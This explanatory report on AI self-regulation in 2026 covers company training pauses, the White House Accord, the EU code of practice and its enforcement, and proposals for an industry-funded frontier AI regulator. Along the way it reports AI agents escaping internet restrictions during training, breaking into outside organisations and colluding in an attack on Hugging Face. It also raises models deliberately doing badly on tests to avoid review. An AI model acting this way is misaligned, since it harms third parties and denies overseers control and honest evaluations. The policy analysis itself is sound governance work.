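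The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. The pledge not to develop a model in the extreme case makes no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. But nobody has authority to interpret the commitments, and a company that writes its own thresholds can usually argue that it has not crossed them.

### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of the rewrite, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, though no law or government order required it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stronger security controls, according to Reuters. On 18 August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on some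 of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

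OpenAI announced its widest pause after an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September it also cancelled a model's release over safety concerns, according to a BBC report cited in MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

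These decisions weaken the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping while its rivals continue. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch during intense competition. The August pause on Astra is also the best evidence that a framework like those promised in Seoul can affect conduct, because OpenAI had defined the critical level before the model approached it. The pause was temporary, however. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model while giving only a small group access to its full hacking abilities, according to Axios.

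The pauses are less reassuring about future dangers. Most followed an incident, and each company decided what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI and Anthropic also had strong reasons of their own to act, since a model that breaks into other organisations exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations and may alarm customers. A developer would have less reason to stop if a customer's misuse of its model threatened mainly strangers. The companies also faced pressure from the US government, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two months before the first pause.

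### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI cancelled its release, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The text takes up one page and the signatures another, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

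Several guests at the White House meeting, including the chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Of the seven companies that made the first promises in July 2023, all but Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection signed this one. Two weeks after the meeting, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

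The opening sentences make every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have "robust internal processes and controls" to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". Each company decides what behavior it intends, so it also sets much of the standard by which others will judge it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that few companies train such models but many more deploy them. It remains unclear whether companies that only deploy them will follow an agreement they did not sign.

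The Accord then sets out four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full. First, each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far the models pursue the goals their developers intended. It must do this during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biological security and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

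That last duty is the most precise in the Accord, because outsiders can recognise a violation when a model breaks into someone else's computers. It also directly addresses the incidents of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by the time of the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The duty to monitor is much vaguer, since "robust" could describe almost any set of controls.

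The next layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that problems are fixed. The Accord sets no minimum size for this team and does not give it the power to stop a release. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already have safety teams, so this promise may change little.

An outside auditor or evaluator must then assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This goes beyond the 2023 commitments, which called for outside testing of models but not of a company's controls. However, well-run controls designed to detect the wrong dangers could still pass, because the auditor examines the controls, much as Responsible Care's auditors examined management systems.

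The Accord leaves the companies to arrange most of the audit. It does not name an auditor or set technical standards for the work, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and negotiate what the examination covers.

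Finally, a committee of independent directors must oversee this work, receive the auditors' reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. Such a committee could help a safety team whose warnings management would rather ignore. Its influence will depend on who controls the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

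The companies also agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. The Accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it commits the companies to the steps whether or not they become law. On paper, this makes the Accord more lasting than the 2023 commitments, which were to end once regulation covered the same issues.

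The Accord contains no deadline or penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also omits several of the 2023 promises, including those to protect model weights, reward people who report vulnerabilities and publish what models can do. The omission of public reporting matters most for checking compliance, because Wang and colleagues could score companies from their published documents, but a company could keep every promise in the Accord without publishing anything.

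### Arguments over the Accord

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei described it as a way "to win safely", according to MercoPress. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Zuckerberg as arguing that multiple layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology. He said the signatories included the leaders of "every major American lab".

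The National Law Review defends the Accord by pointing to finance, health care and manufacturing, where outsiders routinely test a company's controls because managers should not be the only judges of whether those controls work. It argues that outside assessment may suit frontier AI especially well because developers know much more than regulators and detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete. In its view, the Accord's main achievement is that six powerful companies have accepted the principle of outside audits, which legislators can later make compulsory. Crowell & Moring find many of the same principles in the FRONTIER Act and in recent state laws.

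Two academics at Australian universities criticised the Accord in comments to the BBC, according to MercoPress. Kimberlee Weatherall, who teaches law in Sydney, found it "deeply unimpressive" and objected that the companies would decide what safety means. Jeannie Paterson, who works in Melbourne, feared that companies left to police themselves might adopt very few safeguards. The Accord's wording supports Weatherall's criticism, since each company's own intentions are the standard for both its models and its controls. The evidence for Paterson's prediction is mixed so far. In 2026 some companies paused their work, which went beyond anything they had promised, but few had shown publicly how they protected their model weights.

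The most specific objection comes from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the Accord but complains that it does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise even if one gave a rigorous evaluator full access and the other hired the firm that helped design its controls and gave it a narrow list of questions. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, state what they excluded and submit their work to independent review. Her firm would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited auditors, but the Accord's text clearly has the gap she describes.

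Commentators also disagree about what the Accord replaces. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball's report for the privacy association IAPP, took the signing to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had reversed direction since June, when it ordered a scheme for the government to examine models before release, although that scheme was also voluntary. The sentence about future legislation doesn't settle the matter, because supporters of a statute can cite it as the companies' consent in principle, while opponents can argue that the time for one has not yet come.

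### Follow-through to December 2026

The government did more to follow up this pledge than it had for those made in 2023. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. According to Crowell & Moring, the task force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

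Ferguson's role could matter because his commission enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a company falsely told customers that it had carried out an independent audit, the commission might be able to act against it. The commission could not use this power against a company that openly admitted missing a target, and the Accord does not expand that power.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that members of the task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and set the first dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be ready by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet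 by the same day to review compliance with the Accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Standard's article of the same title.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", which Semafor still called nonbinding. The deadlines make the promises easier to check. After 31 December, a journalist can ask each company which auditor it has hired, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

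But the dates mostly concern setting up the controls. An auditor hired by the end of December would start work up to a month before the company's minimum standards were due, and so might have little to audit at first. The companies write those standards themselves. According to the two news outlets, the White House statement gives no date for an auditor's first findings and does not require a company to publish them.

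## The EU code of practice that companies can sign

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Like the White House Accord, the code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign it must still obey the Act.

### How a signature connects to the AI Act

The Act states providers' duties in broad terms. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and training data, and applies to almost every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code supplies details that Article 55 leaves out, including which tests are enough and how many days a company has to report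 an incident.

A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would have otherwise. Under its guidelines for providers, the AI Office will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Other companies should expect more requests for information, because the office will know less about how they comply. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that helps apply the code consistently, so signing gives a company some say in how officials interpret it.

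The code gives companies weaker legal protection than some accounts suggest. The Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. This presumption means that the Commission must assume a company is obeying the Act until it proves otherwise. Until such a standard exists, a company may rely on the code as evidence of compliance, but the code does not carry the presumption that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes to it. The law firm Paul Weiss also notes that the code creates no binding obligations of its own, so the Commission would have to base any fine on the Act.

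### Who wrote the code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, including model providers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency. The experts, who included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 but missed their May deadline for the final version, which appeared three weeks before the Act's duties for model providers took effect.

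The companies had better access to the experts than most other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence in politics, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups in the large online meetings could do little more than vote for the questions they wanted answered. Article 56 of the Act itself sets out unequal roles, allowing the AI Office to invite all model providers to take part in writing a code and giving civil society, academics and other experts a supporting role.

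The experts decided what went into the final text, and companies had no vote on it. The Commission and a board of national officials then judged whether the text was adequate.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, and a provider can argue that its model does not have systemic risk.

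A company that signs this chapter makes ten commitments covering a model's development, release and use. It first writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, it must then examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines levels of risk in advance, tests which level the model has reached, and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, it must give the AI Office a report explaining this judgment.

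*Regulating AI Agents* points out that the code also tells companies to consider the dangers of adaptive learning and collusion between AI systems. In 2026, a year after the code appeared, hundreds of OpenAI's agents colluded in the attack on Hugging Face.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's example safeguards, which include filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, beginning with vetted users. Companies must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company could not find an evaluator after searching.

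Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A company has two days to report after learning that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, rights, property or the environment. These rules are much more precise than anything in the White House Accord.

Other parts of the chapter are vague enough that the Commission has published advice on what they mean. Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who within it is responsible for managing systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report, analyses this commitment and turns it into a checklist. It separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the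 system works. The company must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture", though a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had failed to do so.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page on the code listed 21 signatories to all three chapters: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first list had 26 names, and the largest companies on it have all stayed. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the code covers, because only a few of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models large enough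 for the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta has not signed either. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the refusal in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe. However, De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reports that Meta accepted a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content the following summer.

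xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported that chapter's aims, but it called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Copyright rules can be expensive for a developer that trains on large amounts of other people's text and images. A safety framework costs less to promise, since xAI had already agreed to write one at Seoul.

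Kaplan's complaint about the code's scope has some basis. Article 55 requires a company to evaluate its models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, but doesn't specify independent evaluators, which the code adds. Yet according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the Act itself requires companies to use outside experts. If the AI Office takes the same view, the code will shape what it expects of Meta too, and Meta will have gained little by refusing to sign.

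### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and order corrections. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled. For models on sale before August 2025, these powers begin only in August 2027.

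Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the earlier supervision "very cooperative". The office now expected providers to have signed the code or found another way to meet its three chapters.

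Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Each request had to include its legal basis, a deadline and a warning that the company could be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

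Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, but the Commission has not published a full list. Outsiders therefore can't check whether signatories receive fewer requests than other companies, one of the main advantages the Commission offers them.

On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions about the summer's break-ins. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

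The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month, though it might wait until January. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not penalised either company.

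OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole code, but signing has not protected them from investigation. It may even make their defence harder. The companies could cite the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the breaches could count as a failure to do so. The code also commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The code cannot extend the Act, but if the companies relied on the exemption, they would have to explain why they had publicly accepted a duty that they now considered outside the law.

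### What the maximum fine could deter

The cap on fines limits the penalty (P). A company weighs P, the chance of detection (p) and its good standing (V) against the gain from breaking a rule. A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most 3% of that, or €600 million. In this example, it could earn an extra €300 million by skipping the outside evaluation and releasing a model two months early.

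If the developer doesn't care about its reputation and the Commission always imposes the maximum fine, the chance of detection must exceed 50% to deter a breach. At a 20% chance, the expected fine is €120 million, so the developer would have to value its good standing at more than €180 million to be deterred. If the Commission imposed a third of the maximum, or €200 million, the fine alone would not deter the developer even if the Commission detected every breach.

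The power to take a model off the market lowers the detection chance needed for deterrence. If a temporary withdrawal cost the same developer €1 billion in lost profit on top of the maximum fine, P would rise to €1.6 billion, and a 19% chance of detection would be enough. For a company with significant European sales, the threat of withdrawal can therefore be a stronger deterrent than the fine, though it would have much less effect on a company that earned most of its money elsewhere.

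Signing doesn't change the maximum fine, but it does affect the other terms. The AI Office has the signatory's framework and model reports, so it knows what to check, and a company that has publicly accepted a rule loses more standing by breaking it. Signing could also lower p if officials trusted signatories and inspected them less.

### The disinformation code

The EU has combined a code that companies sign with legislation before. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the companies that signed its first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, when no European law on disinformation backed it. Companies and other signatories agreed a more detailed version in 2022, and each company could choose which commitments to accept.

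Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, warned it, "You can run but you can't hide." Three months later, the main duties of the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms, including Twitter, by then renamed X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under that law over misleading verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. The fine did not punish X for leaving the code, but leaving did not exempt X from the law.

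The European Commission endorsed the disinformation code under the Digital Services Act in February 2025. On 1 July it became what the Commission called a "relevant benchmark" for judging whether large platforms comply with that law. This gave it a legal role similar to the one the AI code had from the start.

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) examined what Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok reported for the first half of 2024. All four signatories had promised to help users recognise disinformation and to work with researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers assessed each platform service against eight commitments and checked the companies' claims against other sources where they could. Of the 32 ratings, 4 were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft scored low on every commitment, which Botan and Meyer thought might partly reflect the lower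 risk of its services. No company gave full and independently verifiable evidence of its results.

Like the scores for the White House commitments, these ratings measure what companies reported, not what they did. Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts, who rated Meta's support for researchers as excellent and TikTok's as poor. But the reviewers had ranked TikTok above Meta on the companies' reports about data access. An AI Office that relied on companies' reports could make the same mistake by rewarding the best documentation.

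Some platforms reduced their commitments as the code's new legal role approached. EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations, reports in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that Google withdrew its search engine and YouTube from the commitments on cooperating with fact-checkers. Microsoft's LinkedIn withdrew from the same commitments, while TikTok stayed on the condition that other platforms did too. All of them could still call themselves signatories. Platforms pay some of the fact-checkers, which gives them an interest in the matter, but the withdrawals are publicly documented.

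TikTok's condition tied its promise to its rivals' conduct. The AI code makes selective signing harder because companies choose whole chapters and cannot drop a single commitment. But a company can still avoid the parts it dislikes most, as xAI did.

In a separate investigation, the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content, and Meta agreed to cut the process from between 11 and 20 clicks to two. The Commission made this commitment binding, with a four-month deadline, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*. Its investigation of Meta's handling of disinformation continues, because no platform has offered strong enough commitments on the remaining issues. The AI Act lets the Commission make an AI company's commitments binding in a similar way, so the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could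 end with the companies signing a second, stricter set of commitments.

### Did the companies weaken the AI code?

The best evidence that the code was diluted concerns fundamental rights. In the third draft, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of optional ones. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested in March 2025 that the draft narrowed a law legislators had already agreed on. The final code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify risks, but discrimination is still not one of the four risks they must always assess.

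It is harder to show that the companies caused the change. They had privileged access and wanted a narrower text, but the experts also had to respect the Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties such risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. The US government was also pressing the EU to weaken the rules. To separate these influences, a researcher would have to compare what each company asked for with what the experts changed afterwards.

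Defenders of the companies' role can point out that many of the frameworks, risk levels and staged releases in the safety chapter resemble what leading developers were already doing. That made the code easier to follow and probably helped persuade most of those developers to sign. It also meant the code required less of them than it might have. Still, Meta would probably not have refused to sign a text that companies had thoroughly weakened. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, and the final safety chapter kept outside evaluation and short reporting deadlines.

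Companies' participation seems to have made the code more usable but somewhat narrower. A larger weakness is that each company still defines its own risk levels and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to enforce the code in full. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to develop the means to check claims about computing power and test results. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission has started building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the work.

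## An industry-funded regulator for frontier AI

A self-regulatory organisation for AI would be a private body that the industry funds and a public agency supervises. It would take over part of each company's decision about how much risk is acceptable. On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed such a body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would test the most capable models, including his own company's. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers.

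### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public must generally join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and registers over 600,000 people who work for them. Members pay fees that depend on their revenue, staff and trading. In 2023, FINRA spent roughly $1.4 billion and imposed about $88 million in fines, or about 6% of its spending, so it depends far more on fees.

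FINRA writes rules on matters such as advertising and sales, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public. In its largest case, in 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers and for outages that kept them from trading. It also ordered Robinhood to pay customers about $12.6 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which usually invites public comment and can reject them. A member can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

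FINRA's board must also have more public governors than industry governors. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to act against dealers who coordinated prices on the Nasdaq stock market. The association then agreed to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

### Hassabis's plan, step by step

The new body would first decide which models to cover by choosing a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Any model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class". The body would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Hassabis wants the system to cover models from any country, including those that anyone can download, but to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

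These thresholds could cover capable models trained with too little computation to fall under New York's law, but a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be covered. A developer might also make a model do badly on the chosen tests to avoid review. Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier lab label, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

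At first, these companies would voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a company that gave testers a week would comply. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would develop its first tests with the companies, then build the skill to write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It would also encourage companies to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research.

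Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis sets no date for this step and doesn't explain who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU code, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but told Kahn's readers that the proposal lacked "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system.

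The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay skilled engineers and run large tests. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of companies, government and open-source developers. He hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026.

Finally, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. This would be its greatest power, but Hassabis doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or what voting rule would apply.

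Like any check tied to release, the review would come too late to prevent break-ins during training or testing. Kahn adds that a condition for entering the American market wouldn't stop another country from building a dangerous model for its own military.

### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a stronger regulator in June. He argued that frontier models, like aircraft, should undergo technical testing under an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four dangers that qualified outside testers would check for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block a model or withdraw it from the market.

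Amodei and Hassabis both want outside tests before release, but they disagree about who should make the final decision and when. Amodei's agency could stop a release from its first day, as Axios points out, whereas Hassabis's body would have to earn that power. Hassabis's version is easier to start, since companies could begin sharing models without waiting for Congress. Amodei's would work even if a company refused to cooperate, but Congress would first have to pass a law and the agency would have to hire people able to judge the tests. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum led by the United States.

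Anthropic's own draft of such a law was much more cautious than the essay. *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

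Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The June order against Anthropic supports him, since the Commerce Department needed neither a judge nor public proof of a danger on this scale. A defender of the draft could answer that involving a judge would protect companies from retaliation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

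Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November and outlined legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, which would cover the period Hassabis's review leaves out. The government could again block models it judged unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still opposed a full pause, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

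### From a draft order to self-policing

Hassabis's plan won support from people who rarely agree. Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and had argued in 2023 that AI companies should sign agreements. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn.

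Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the version in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would both help set its standards. AI companies had complained that the government's interventions in June were improvised, and banks wanted protection from AI-driven hacking. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump hadn't yet seen it.

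Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. The administration nevertheless circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies with the most advanced models. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had made no further progress. The timing fits Zuckerberg's objection but doesn't prove that it caused the delay.

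The administration then moved towards asking companies to regulate themselves. The White House Accord of late September created no regulator. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that Bessent, in an interview published on 3 October, called some AI leaders' warnings alarmist and urged the industry to regulate itself. Clayton once chaired the SEC, so he knows FINRA's system well, but Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his view that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still counted a FINRA for AI among ideas that people had only suggested.

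An executive order could have started the voluntary stage, but probably not the compulsory one. Brokers must join FINRA because Congress wrote that duty into securities law, and the duty does not cover AI developers. Congress has given two other agencies roles comparable to the SEC's, over futures trading and horse racing, although Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Each of these arrangements needed a law for its own industry, which suggests that compulsory membership for AI developers would too.

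### Money, access, secrets and tests

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a FINRA-style body could work but think its design leaves five problems unsolved. The Council on Foreign Relations published their article nine days after Hassabis's essay. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

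Independence is the most familiar of the five. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA is different because brokers can't take their fees to a more lenient rival. An AI regulator would have that protection only once membership became compulsory. It would also have very few members. If five companies shared its costs equally, losing one would cut its budget by a fifth, and few departures would affect FINRA's budget that much.

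Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work so that companies' money couldn't influence the rules. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions such as the research organisation RAND would do the evaluations. This is more demanding than a public majority on the board, since board members' interests can change after appointment. But somebody must supply the neutral money, and Kahn thinks much of the plan's appeal to the White House is that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay.

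Independent testers also need access to models. Companies now decide what outsiders may see, usually one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues propose that each company sign a multi-year contract covering both its payments and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. Such a contract could make the voluntary stage much stronger, because a company that withdrew its funding or access would visibly breach it.

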